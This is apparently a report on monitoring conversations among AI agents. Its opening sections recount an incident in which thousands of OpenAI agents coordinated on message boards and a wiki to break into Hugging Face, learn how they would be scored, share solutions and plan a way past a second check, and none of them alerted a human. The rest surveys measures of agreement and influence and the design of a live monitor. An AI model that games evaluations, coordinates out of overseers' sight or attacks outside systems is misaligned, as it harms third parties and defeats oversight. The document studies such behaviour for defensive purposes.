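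Something similar happened in public in May and June, when thousands of OpenAI's agents used an old German programming wiki to exchange messages. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes how the wiki's moderator noticed spam on 2 June and then spent weeks of evenings deleting pages one by one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) gives a higher count of about 18,000 posts, and reports that OpenAI knew of the matter but acknowledged it only after others had found out. The moderator saw far more of the conversation than most people at OpenAI did, but treated it as spam.

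### Signs that no single log contained

The first real message on the main July board came from an agent that was stuck on its task and wanted ideas. In that agent's log, the message is an ordinary request for help, except for where the agent posted it. METR found that three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Only somebody looking at the whole board could have seen this growth.

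The same is true of how the agents divided their work. One agent with a large budget took over another's notes and began handing out assignments. It was responsible for about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that began with this coordinator. Each of those nine agents' logs would show a request from a peer, but might not include the coordinator's name.

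On 11 July, about 20 per cent of the board's agents were involved in the Hugging Face effort until one of them confirmed a way to read files there. The share then climbed to over 90 per cent within hours, though some of those agents may have taken part only briefly.

OpenAI later found a pattern that points to a cause. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Someone reading a single log would see an agent failing at a difficult task, which is common in a hard test. Somebody had to match the messages with the tasks to see that the board was filling up with agents in the same position.

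A simple live count might not have revealed all this. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but 87 per cent of them were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files, so a chart of entries per hour would mostly have tracked file transfers. The messages were also hard to understand out of context. METR's investigators had to find out which agents had written and read a message, and what those agents were doing at the time, before they could classify it with any confidence.

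The agents did not raise the alarm either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. But when METR had a model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, the model found between three and six, and none of them tried to.

### Six days with a million entries

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between the end of July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the board. About 200 more transcripts arrived during the first visit, and the full set of board entries arrived late on the last day of that visit.

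After the second visit, the investigators suspected that they were still missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated that they had roughly 30 per cent of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts (some of which they already had), which it chose by simply searching for agents that had used the board. This raised coverage to over 90 per cent. The investigators revised their report substantially after each visit, so a reader of the first draft would have understood the group's behaviour much less well.

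They tested completeness by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the remaining one.

The transcripts did not include the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method by hiding known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, although estimates could be off by hours where clock readings were scarce. A live monitor would have recorded the times directly by noting when each message arrived. Some of the records were also unreliable, and the two reports seem to disagree on whether false entries reached the stored logs.

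Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was.

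GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out. The investigators also had no access to the internal model behind the other 95 per cent, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. METR says that these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks.

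### What only the later reading established

As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI connected the board with the attack before 20 July. The number of agents, how they divided the work and their reasons became clear only in the following weeks. The two reports still explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. METR analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that the main motive was to learn about the scoring for about 60 per cent and to get solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30 per cent. A model classified the motives, METR had no time to check the results closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

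The agents believed that a second check would examine how they had reached each answer, and they developed an elaborate shared plan to get past it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out within hours of opening the board. A monitor that looked for a sensible motive might have had trouble interpreting such an unnecessary plan.

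OpenAI also went back over the agents' reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, had risen sharply.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The cause remains unexplained; METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity fell, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code the next day. This was the biggest interruption of the attack before Hugging Face stepped in, and it may have been unrelated to anyone noticing the attack.

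### Whether a better monitor would have prevented it

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on its agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and gives no false alarm rate. No one can calculate that rate from METR's data, because METR studied only the agents that had used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

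We can't tell from one case whether a better monitor would have prevented the attack. An earlier alert might have led to a shutdown, or only to the same advice as on 27 June. A shutdown might have stopped the agents for good, or they might have started again, as they did in July.

OpenAI's new procedure addresses the gap between an alert and its interpretation. Staff who receive a page are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before they stop them. An alert like the one on 27 June would still be difficult, because the staff had a ready explanation that was correct but incomplete, and somebody in a hurry could have taken it as grounds to let the agents continue.

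## How do agreement, influence and silence develop over the turns?

METR's message counts show how quickly the July board grew, but not whether its agents were coming to agree, which agents followed others, or how many requests went unanswered. Researchers have measures for all of these, but have mostly tried them on small groups in simulated discussions. A monitor could calculate nearly all of these measures from the conversation so far. Some are informative after a single round, while others need more turns than most conversations have.

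### Agreement in words

One way to measure agreement is to compare what the agents write. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two such lists, u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Reza calculated it for the stances of two debaters at the end of every round.

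In the larger of two experiments, two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, debated 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. One agent played an evidence-driven analyst trying to find the truth, and the other an ethicist trying to persuade. The moderator was neutral, and the agents were not instructed to agree. The similarity of their final stances averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, which Reza interprets as a robust tendency to seek consensus.

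That is probably too strong, because there is no figure for two agents who simply disagree, and their similarity would not be zero. Two texts about the TSA, the American airport security agency, have a lot in common even if one calls for abolishing it and the other defends it. In the case study on abolishing the TSA, similarity rose from 0.715 after the first round to 0.952 and then 1.000. In another, on whether critics judge films by their ideology, it went from 0.793 to 0.726 and then 0.770, and Reza presents this debate as a case of polarisation. An average of 0.88 is therefore about halfway between the polarised debate's final score and perfect agreement. The four extra rounds added 0.012, which is small compared with the standard deviation between debates of 0.081.

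Each round's values are more useful than the average because they compare a debate with its own beginning and show how early most of the movement happens. The TSA debaters' stances shifted by 0.248 in the first round, 0.159 in the second and 0.062 in the third, measured as cosine distance (1 minus the similarity). In a debate that started from a racist claim about Detroit, the shifts were 0.557, 0.101 and 0.038. A monitor that takes its first reading at the end of round 1 misses most of the shift, so it needs each agent's opinion from before the debate.

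Convergence also depends on the instructions. In the second experiment, two agents with contrarian personas debated 100 topics for five rounds. Under a neutral moderator, their final similarity varied widely. With a moderator whose persona was to build consensus, more of the debates ended in high similarity. A monitor that treated rising agreement as a warning sign would have to take the moderator's role into account.

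### Narrowing, measured in three ways

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, studied agreement on a smaller unit of text. Their agents gave each online comment a short thematic label, as social scientists do with interview material. The researchers picked 500 comments on which human annotators had disagreed. They ran each comment with groups of two, three and five agents and with one to five rounds of discussion, for a total of 7,500 discussions. Each agent first wrote a label alone. The agents then revised their labels in a fixed order, after seeing one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns, and each wrote a final label.

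The study measures shared wording with ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between texts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is 2L / (m + n). "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", two labels from the study, share three words in order, so they score 6/8, or 0.75. "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassionate Condemnation" express related ideas but score zero.

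Parfenova and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the labels, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary. The method finds the distances from each label to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the labels fill a space of d dimensions evenly, then

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d).

In one dimension, half the labels would have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with only one in 256 in eight dimensions. The method estimates the dimension, d, from the observed ratios of these two distances.

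In the groups of five, the dimension fell from 7.66 for the first labels to 0.42 for the last, and in the groups of three it fell from 7.94 to 0.64. In the groups of two, it hardly changed (13.55 to 13.11). The values below 1 are odd, since points along a line already have one dimension. They can arise when a label has a near-copy and the other labels are much further away, so some of the fall may reflect copied wording rather than a narrowing of ideas. But the pairs also came to share much of their wording, and their dimension stayed high, so copying doesn't fully explain the pattern.

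Each measure gives a different answer for when the agents converged. Intrinsic dimension fell most at the first exchange in the groups of three and five. ROUGE rose most at the end. Average cosine similarity rose slowly during the discussion and fell back at the last step. At that step, the agents wrote a synthesis from the whole history instead of revising a label, and the new instruction may have caused part of the jump in shared wording.

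A live monitor can compute ROUGE and cosine similarity as soon as two agents have written something. Intrinsic dimension is much less practical. Parfenova and colleagues estimated it mainly from the pooled labels of all the comments, whereas a single discussion among five agents provides only five labels a round.

None of the scores measures whether the agents were right to converge. In one discussion, the agents started with five different labels, including one that named both compassion fatigue and the blaming of policy, and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The researchers regard this as a loss of nuance. In another, the agents settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which the researchers regard as a gain in clarity. ROUGE-L rose steeply in both, by 0.61 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

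### Agreement on the right answer

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, avoids the ambiguity of wording by having agents make numerical decisions. In the simpler of two tasks, four agents decide how many workers each of three jobs will need per shift. They all know the normal workload, and each has one private fact about the coming week. An agent's position is its three numbers. Combining all the facts gives a correct answer, which no agent is given. In the harder task, six agents hold facts that need interpreting. Two of the facts describe the same contract in different units, and another contract is added and then cancelled.

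If agent i's position in round r is xᵢ and the average position is c, the spread of a group of n agents is

D = (|x₁ − c| + … + |xₙ − c|) / n,

the mean distance from the average. It is available from the first round on, and it falls as the agents come together. But it doesn't show who is apart from whom. Suppose five agents estimate the workers needed for one job. If four of them write 10 and one writes 15, the average is 11 and the spread is 1.6. If they write 9, 9, 11, 13 and 13, the average is again 11 and the spread again 1.6. One group has a lone dissenter and the other has no common view at all. To find the dissenter, a monitor has to keep the five separate distances.

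Gao therefore also applies stricter tests. A group agrees if its highest and lowest estimates for every job are at most one worker apart. It is accurate if its median is within one worker of the correct answer for every job. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and exchanged messages for ten rounds. Depending on the run, they read one another's numbers alone, with explanations, or with a fixed sentence that contained no facts.

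With explanations, 220 of 240 groups in the simpler task ended both accurate and in agreement, compared with 8 with numbers alone and none with the empty sentence. In the harder task, explanations produced 164 accurate groups, but only 92 of them also agreed. In the other 72, the median was right but the members still disagreed. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, account for 78 of the 92 groups that did both, so the result probably doesn't apply to agents in general.

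The results by round show changes that the final score leaves out. In the simpler task with explanations, the number of groups that were both accurate and in agreement rose from 88 after round 2 to 220 after round 10. In the harder task, it rose only from 75 to 92. Of the 193 groups in the harder task that had an accurate median at some point, 37 later lost it and 29 of those ended without it, which left 164 accurate at the end.

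A live monitor can usually calculate agreement from the messages but not accuracy, because accuracy requires the correct answer, and a company that already had it would not need the agents to discuss the question. In the harder task with numbers alone, only one of the 38 groups that ended in agreement was right. Open-ended decisions are harder still to monitor because, as Gao notes, someone must first find a valid way to turn statements into positions.

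### Conformity and polarisation

An agent conforms when it moves its position towards the majority's. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, measured this in a simulated online forum. Agents with fixed personas and opening stances discussed a controversial question, such as whether governments should adopt strict environmental policies. They posted in a set order for five rounds and could read everything. The researchers ran 25 discussions for each model and recorded every agent's stance after each round on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

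The conformity rate is

CR = changes towards the majority / opportunities to change.

Each agent has four opportunities to conform, one after each round except the last. The paper mentions both five and six agents, so a discussion has 20 or 24 opportunities. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 19.45 per cent, or roughly four or five conforming changes per discussion. The reasoning model o1-mini had a rate of 3.13 per cent, or less than one change per discussion. GPT-4o was not one of the small models, although according to the abstract smaller models conform more. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

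A low rate of moving towards the majority can mean that an agent resists the majority or that it seldom changes its mind about anything. An agent that moves towards the majority five times in 20 has a rate of 25 per cent, whether or not it also moves away from it five times. A monitor should therefore count changes in both directions, and it has to use the majority as it stood before each change. An analyst with the finished transcript might use the final majority instead, which would make an early dissenter whom the others later joined appear to have conformed.

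For polarisation, Lin and colleagues use the average strength of opinion. If p(s) is the share of agents with stance s in round r, then

P = Σ |s| × p(s),

which runs from 0, when everyone is neutral, to 2, when everyone is at one extreme or the other. (The paper works out an example as 0.83 that by this formula comes to about 1.0.) The change from round 1 to round 5 shows whether opinions hardened. "Group polarisation" in social psychology means that a group becomes more extreme through discussion, often all in the same direction. People who hear the word usually think of a split, yet P is 2 both for a group that unanimously and strongly supports a proposal and for one divided into two hostile halves.

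A separate fragmentation index measures the split. With A as the share of agents in favour and B as the share against,

F = 1 − |A − B| / (A + B).

F is 1 when supporters and opponents are equal in number and 0 when one side has no agents. Neutral agents don't count, so a group with one supporter, one opponent and eight neutral agents scores 1, and a group with only neutral agents has no score. In the last round, F was 0.13 for GPT-4o, whose agents mostly ended in favour, and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-72B, whose groups kept a strong opposition.

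The measures respond differently to turn 6 of the supplier exchange. Support for Alder is scored +1 and opposition −1. Before turn 6, two agents are in favour and one is against, so P is 1 and F is 0.67. After turn 6, all three are in favour. F drops to 0 and the conformity count goes up by one, but P is still 1 because nobody's opinion became stronger or weaker. All these numbers would be the same if the price agent had produced a renewed certificate.

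Gao tried to distinguish learning from imitation. In the simpler staffing task, every private fact contained a distinctive number, so Gao could trace which facts an agent had read. Gao then checked whether each change of position brought the agent closer to the answer those facts implied, closer to the other agents' positions, or both. In the groups that shared explanations, agents kept their position 87 per cent of the time. Of the 1,118 changes, 576 were towards the facts only and 43 towards the other agents only. Another 475 were towards both, since the others had often moved to the answer already, and 24 were towards neither.

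This suggests that plain imitation was rare in that task, though for more than two-fifths of the changes the analysis cannot distinguish imitation from learning. Gao treats the categories as geometric descriptions, not causes. Few real conversations have facts this easy to trace, but the supplier exchange comes close. There, a monitor could check whether anything about the certificate's renewal had appeared between the objection and its withdrawal.

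### Influence

To find out who influences whom, researchers often look at the order of events. Granger causality tests whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another series that already use the second series' own past. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) is an early application of this test to language-model agents. The study was modelled on the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, with one agent playing a guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. In each conversation, the guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with five open models, then dropped two of the models because their agents kept confusing the roles.

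Automatic classifiers scored each message for toxicity, harassment and violence. Let Y be one agent's score at each turn and X the other's. The test compares two predictions:

Y at turn t = α₀ + α₁ × (Y at t − 1) + error

Y at turn t = α₀ + α₁ × (Y at t − 1) + γ × (X at t − 1) + error

If the guard's last message helps to predict the prisoner's next one, the second equation leaves a smaller error. With RSS₁ and RSS₂ as the sums of squared errors of the two equations, the test statistic is

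F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / RSS₂) × (T − k) / m,

where T is the number of observations, k the number of coefficients in the longer equation (three) and m the number of added terms (one). A large F means that the added term improved the prediction by more than chance would explain. The series must also not drift. If guard and prisoner both simply calm down over time, each will seem to predict the other. Campedelli and colleagues checked for this and, where they found drift, used the changes from turn to turn instead.

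No more than 25 per cent of the conversations in any scenario gave a significant result, in either direction. The researchers conclude that the agents did not react to each other in this respect, and that hostility came mainly from their personas, above all the guard's. An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, which also supports the finding about personas. But the test can't rule out reactions. Ten messages give nine observations at most, so T − k is 6, and F must exceed about 6 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. To reach that, the other agent's last message would have to roughly halve the remaining squared error, and many real reactions are too weak to do so.

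The test is also unsuitable for live use because successful persuasion in these conversations usually happened before there were enough messages to run it. With three coefficients, the calculation is impossible until each agent has written about five messages, and a reliable result would take dozens. In the same study, when the prisoner talked the guard into an extra hour, it was within the prisoner's first three messages in 87 per cent of cases with Llama 3 and 84 per cent with Command-r.

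Even a clear result would show only prediction, as Campedelli and colleagues stress. Prediction is weakest as evidence of influence when all the agents read the same text. Suppose a search result in a shared channel at turn 3 shows that Alder's certificate has expired. The compliance agent writes next and withdraws its support for Alder, and the delivery agent does the same on its later turn. Across many such conversations, the compliance agent's position would predict the delivery agent's next position very well. But the delivery agent had read the search result too, and might have withdrawn its support even if no other agent had written. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to make the same change independently, because they tend to respond to the same text in the same way.

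Parfenova and colleagues measure influence with a matrix for every round that compares each agent's label with the label every other agent wrote one round earlier. Early on, the agents' labels stayed close to what Gemma and Deepseek had written before, and later Llama 3.3 became the more influential source by this measure. But all five agents had read the same comment and the same summaries, which could also make their labels similar. In the last rounds, nearly all the values in the matrix rose, as one would expect when everyone is writing almost the same label, so a high value at that stage is weak evidence of who followed whom.

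Separating influence from a shared source takes an experiment, such as replaying the conversation with one agent's message removed or changed. Gao's comparison of three kinds of message comes close to this. The agents, facts and tasks were the same, and only what the agents could read from one another differed, so the gap between 220 successes and 8 is good evidence that the explanations made the difference. But it doesn't show which agent's explanation influenced which other agent, and a monitor that only reads the conversation can't run the experiment.

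### Silence and replies

Silence is difficult to measure because a message with no reply may still get one. If the recording stops a minute after an agent posts, it is unclear whether the other agents would have replied later. Statisticians call a case censored when observation ends before the event has happened. Survival analysis, which comes from medical research on how long patients live, handles censored cases by counting each one for as long as it was observed.

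Suppose ten objections appear on a message board. Two get a reply in the first minute. Two others are still unanswered when the recording ends, one minute after they were posted. One of the remaining six gets a reply in the second minute. Counting three replies out of ten gives 30 per cent, which treats the two recent objections as if they were still unanswered after two minutes. Leaving them out gives three out of eight, or 37.5 per cent, which is too high because it discards only unanswered objections. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of remaining unanswered in each minute, 8/10 × 5/6 = 0.67, so the chance of a reply within two minutes is 33 per cent.

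The chance that the event happens at step t, given that it hasn't happened before, is called the hazard:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

where T is the step at which the event happens. The hazard is a natural quantity for live use, because it depends only on what a monitor already knows at step t. The monitor can't estimate it from the conversation in front of it, however. It needs rates from many earlier ones.

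*Fast Response or Silence* applies this approach to 223,316 comments from Moltbook's first week. Only 9.6 per cent of the comments got a direct reply while the archive was running. Among those that did, the median wait was 4.55 seconds, and 98 per cent of the replies came within five minutes. An average waiting time would mix how quickly agents replied with how rarely they did. Replies in both directions were rarer still, occurring in only 1 per cent of the pairs of agents in which one replied to the other within a thread.

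On Moltbook, about 9.4 per cent of comments had a reply after five minutes and 9.8 per cent after an hour. A comment that was still unanswered after five minutes therefore had less than a one in 200 chance of a reply in the rest of the hour. This suggests that a monitor there could treat five minutes of silence as a sign that a reply was very unlikely.

The right time to wait for a reply varies with the subject. Casual forums made up about 85 per cent of the comments and received 90 per cent of their replies within 25 seconds. In the philosophical forums, 90 per cent of replies arrived within 48 minutes, and under 2 per cent of comments got any reply. A threshold based on the whole site would mostly reflect the casual forums.

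The archive also has no comments for a period of 41.7 hours. It has more than 38,000 posts from the same period, so the recording of comments probably failed while the agents stayed active. Some comments from just before the gap may have had replies that are missing from the archive. The study repeated the analysis using only comments from after the gap, and the results were nearly the same (9.7 per cent and again 4.55 seconds).

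In a sample from six Reddit forums, mostly on programming and data science, 36 per cent of comments got a reply. The subjects differ, so this isn't a clean comparison between people and agents. According to the study, the low rate on Moltbook could come from how the site ranks or limits posts, or from agents running on a schedule.

An agent can also fall silent, perhaps because it has nothing to add or because it has left. An observer with only the transcript would have to guess, for instance by continuing to count the agent's last position, which makes it look as if the agent still holds that view. Gao ran some groups in which one member left, either silently or with an announcement. Among groups that could read the departing member's explanations, 41 of 48 still reached an accurate agreement after a silent exit, and 32 of 48 after an announced one. Gao ran each combination of model and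 task only once, so the difference may be due to chance. But a departure need not undo an agreement, because the departed agent's facts stay in the conversation.

### How long a commitment lasts

Survival analysis can also measure how long an agent holds out before giving way. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended its run. Across 84,540 runs from eight models, the researchers varied the agents' personas, whether they could see what others had done, and whether they had to question themselves before deciding.

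In 17.6 per cent of the runs, the agent claimed the reward early. (The raw counts give 16.6 per cent, so the published figure is probably an average over the experimental conditions.) All the other runs are censored at step 20, since nobody knows whether those agents would have held out for 30 steps. Agents were by far the most likely to claim at the first step, when 6.2 per cent did so. Based on the published totals, an agent still waiting after that had an average chance of about 0.7 per cent of claiming at each of the remaining 19 steps. The paper reports a median of about 17 steps before agents claimed, which is hard to reconcile with more than a third of the claims coming at step 1.

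How the hazard changed over time also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of failures near the end, so a first half without failures did not rule out later ones. Two models with the same overall failure rate could therefore need monitoring at different times. *Time-To-Inconsistency* also treats failure as an event that occurs at a particular time, using 36,951 conversational turns from nine models.

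Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated how each condition changed the odds that an agent would claim the reward at a given step. A child persona multiplied those odds by 8.65 compared with an adult one. Seeing what other agents had done made practically no difference. Yet 5 per cent of the agents who could see others and claimed the reward gave the others' behaviour as their reason, while none of the isolated agents did. Someone who read only the stated reasons would have found social influence that doesn't show up in the claim rates.

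The agents in this experiment saw at most a summary of what others had done and never argued with them, so the results are little evidence about discussions, but the method would be easy to apply to them. In the supplier exchange, the measured time would run from turn 3, when the compliance agent objects, to turn 6, when it withdraws the objection. In other purchases, the objection might still stand when the order goes out, and those cases would be counted as censored. With enough past purchases, a company could estimate how likely an objection is to be withdrawn at each turn, and compare objections that got an answer with those that got only pressure.

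The table compares the measures by what a monitor would need in order to use them.

| Measure | Data it needs | Earliest point at which it means anything | What a whole-transcript average hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of stances (cosine) | Each agent's stance before the discussion and after every round | After round 1, given the opening stances | Agents that drift apart and partly return |
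| Shared wording (ROUGE) | Each agent's answer in every round | First answers for the level, round 1 for a change | A jump at the final step |
| Intrinsic dimension | Answers from many conversations at the same stage | After round 1, for a collection only | Narrowing at the first exchange |
| Spread of positions | A numerical position for every agent present | Round 1 | Agreement that forms and breaks up again |
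| Accurate agreement | Positions and the correct answer | Round 1 in a test, and usually never in live use | Groups that found the right answer and lost it |
| Conformity rate | Each agent's stance and the majority before each change | Round 2 | Who gave way, and when |
| Polarisation and fragmentation | Stances on a common scale | Round 1 | The turn at which one side disappears |
| Lagged prediction | Scores for each message in order, and a record of who had read what | About five messages per agent as a bare minimum, dozens in practice | Which agent moved first |
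| Share and speed of replies | Times, reply links and the end of the recording | Once a message has waited longer than most replies take | Very fast replies to very few messages |
| Hazard of giving way | The step of each such event in many earlier conversations | Step 1, using rates from those conversations | Early or late peaks in risk |

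## How is a live monitor built?

To calculate any of these measures during a conversation, a program has to receive each message, identify who wrote it and what it answers, and put the messages in order. It can then update its representation of the conversation, score it, decide whether the score justifies an alarm, and act. It also has to store the messages and its results. Much of this is ordinary software engineering, and several of the difficulties arise before a language model scores anything.

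### The path of one message

To evaluate turn 6 of the supplier exchange, in which the compliance agent drops its objection to Alder, the monitor first needs a copy of the message. Either the program that runs the agents sends one, or software on the network makes one. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes the network approach for agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. It defines the records that a gateway (a shared point that messages pass through) or a sidecar (a helper program beside each agent) should produce. This approach doesn't depend on the agents' own code, but it misses messages between agents that run inside the same program.

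The monitor turns the copy into an event record. An invented one for turn 6 might look like this:

```
{
  "conversation": "seals-17",
  "message": "m6",
  "sender": "compliance",
  "sender_count": 2,
  "recipients": ["price", "delivery"],
  "replies_to": ["m4", "m5"],
  "had_read": ["m1", "m2", "m3", "m4", "m5"],
  "sent_at": "10:00:41.2",
  "received_at": "10:00:41.9",
  "text": "Those are fair points. I now support Alder."
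}
```

The sender count shows that this is the compliance agent's second message. If the monitor received only the agent's first and third messages, it could detect from the count that the second was missing. Without the reply links, "those are fair points" could be a reply to the price agent, the delivery agent or both. If the agents' software doesn't supply the links, the monitor has to guess them from the wording. The list of messages the agent had read keeps the monitor from flagging the agent for ignoring a message it never saw.

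The monitor carries a state from one turn to the next. In the simplest design, the state is the whole conversation so far. A more compact state for the supplier exchange would list each agent's position and each objection, with any evidence against it. After turn 5, it would show two agents for Alder, one for Birch, and one open objection (the expired certificate) with no evidence against it. Turn 6 changes the compliance agent's position to Alder and the objection's status to withdrawn.

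The score can now depend on the state as well as the message. For example, a rule could give a high score whenever an agent withdraws an objection that nobody has answered with evidence. If the price agent had produced a renewed certificate in turn 4, the state would contain that evidence, and the same message in turn 6 would get a low score. A judge model would probably have to decide whether "renewals are usually a formality" counts as evidence, and the accuracy of such models is a separate question.

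The monitor then compares the score with a threshold, which determines how often it raises false alarms. If the score is high enough, it acts, for example by holding the order in turn 7 and asking for the current certificate. The whole loop, in simplified form, is:

```
repeat:
    for each new event e:
        store(e)
        if e is a copy of an earlier event:
            ignore it
        else if e belongs before an event that already has a score:
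            state = the saved state from just before e's place
            put e and all later events in the queue
        else:
            put e in the queue

    while the first event in the queue is ready:
        e = next event from the queue
        state = update(state, e)
        score = assess(state, e)
        store(state, score)
        if score >= threshold and e has no alarm yet:
            act(e, score)
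```

An event is ready when the monitor has received the messages that the event answers and no earlier messages are expected. This wait needs a time limit, because a message that never arrives would otherwise block the queue forever.

The loop stores each message before doing anything else, so a crash during scoring doesn't lose it. It also stores the state it used to compute each score. Without that state, someone investigating a missed alarm later can't tell whether the monitor scored the evidence wrongly or never received it.

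### What standard traces record

Companies can record events in the common formats defined by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, so that tools from different vendors can read the same data. The basic unit is the span, which records one operation from start to end. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defined names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. By the end of that month, it also had a name for invoking a whole workflow. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 distinguishes calls to remote agents from calls to agents within the same framework.

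A span for invoking an agent can include the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, the number of tokens and an identifier for the conversation. These attributes cover part of the record for turn 6, but the span has no attribute for the agent that made the call, the recipients of the resulting message, or the earlier message it answers.

Spans can also have a parent, so when agents delegate work, a trace (a set of linked spans) may show that a manager agent started a worker. In a debate, however, a control program usually invokes all the agents, so their spans share a parent and the trace shows no links among the debaters.

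Parent links can also be missing. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the open-source website system Drupal, mentions a trail that a user had to reconstruct by hand. It leaves for later the related problem that sub-agents' spans are not attached to those of the agents that called them.

The conversation identifier doesn't solve this. If each of the three purchasing agents keeps its own message history with its own identifier, the supplier exchange may appear as three separate conversations. Software should supply the identifier when it is readily available, such as when a framework manages the message history, and the monitoring company Honeycomb requires it for grouping an agent's traces.

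The closest thing to the "had read" field is an attribute for the model's input messages, which contains the chat history in the order the model received it. It would show whether the compliance agent had received the price agent's reply when it wrote turn 6. But recording it is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that it is likely to contain personal data. A company that records neither input nor output messages can see how long each agent took and how many tokens it used, but not what the agents wrote to one another.

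According to the AI company TinyFish, the conventions are written as if the reader is looking for bugs. They don't yet cover records of approvals, which an auditor needs to find out who authorised a decision.

Timing is also a problem for live use, because tracing software normally sends a span only after the operation has ended. If a manager agent works for ten minutes, the monitor may receive the workers' spans long before the manager's span, and has to interpret them without it.

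The conventions may still change. In April, OpenTelemetry labelled nearly all the agent attributes "Development", meaning they aren't yet stable. According to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, the conventions now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, described them as still in development after the move. A monitor should therefore store the format version with each record.

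A shared format also doesn't give a company access to other companies' records. If an outside firm ran the compliance agent, the manufacturer would see the messages exchanged between the companies, but perhaps not the certificate database the agent consulted. Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format to specify which model, tools and data an agent used, with rules from the start on who may read the logs and how long anyone may keep them. For conversations, the format would also have to record the missing links between messages.

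### Agents that write at the same time

The supplier exchange has a clear order because its agents took turns. Agents that run in parallel may write messages that have no meaningful order. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, dealt with the same problem for networks of computers, and defined what it means for one event to happen before another without using clocks. Applied to agents, event a happened before event b if

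- the same agent did both, and a came first;
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt; or
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. The definition corresponds to the time-respecting paths between agents, applied to single events. A language-model agent should count as receiving a message when the message enters the model's input, not when it arrives in an inbox. If two agents share a file, writing to it should count as sending and reading it as receiving.

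Lamport also describes a simple counter that respects this order. Each agent keeps a number, raises it between events and attaches it to every message. An agent that receives a message with a higher or equal number raises its own above it. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one agent has sent one message and another has sent five, and neither has read anything from the other. Their latest messages may be numbered 1 and 5, although the first had no effect on the second.

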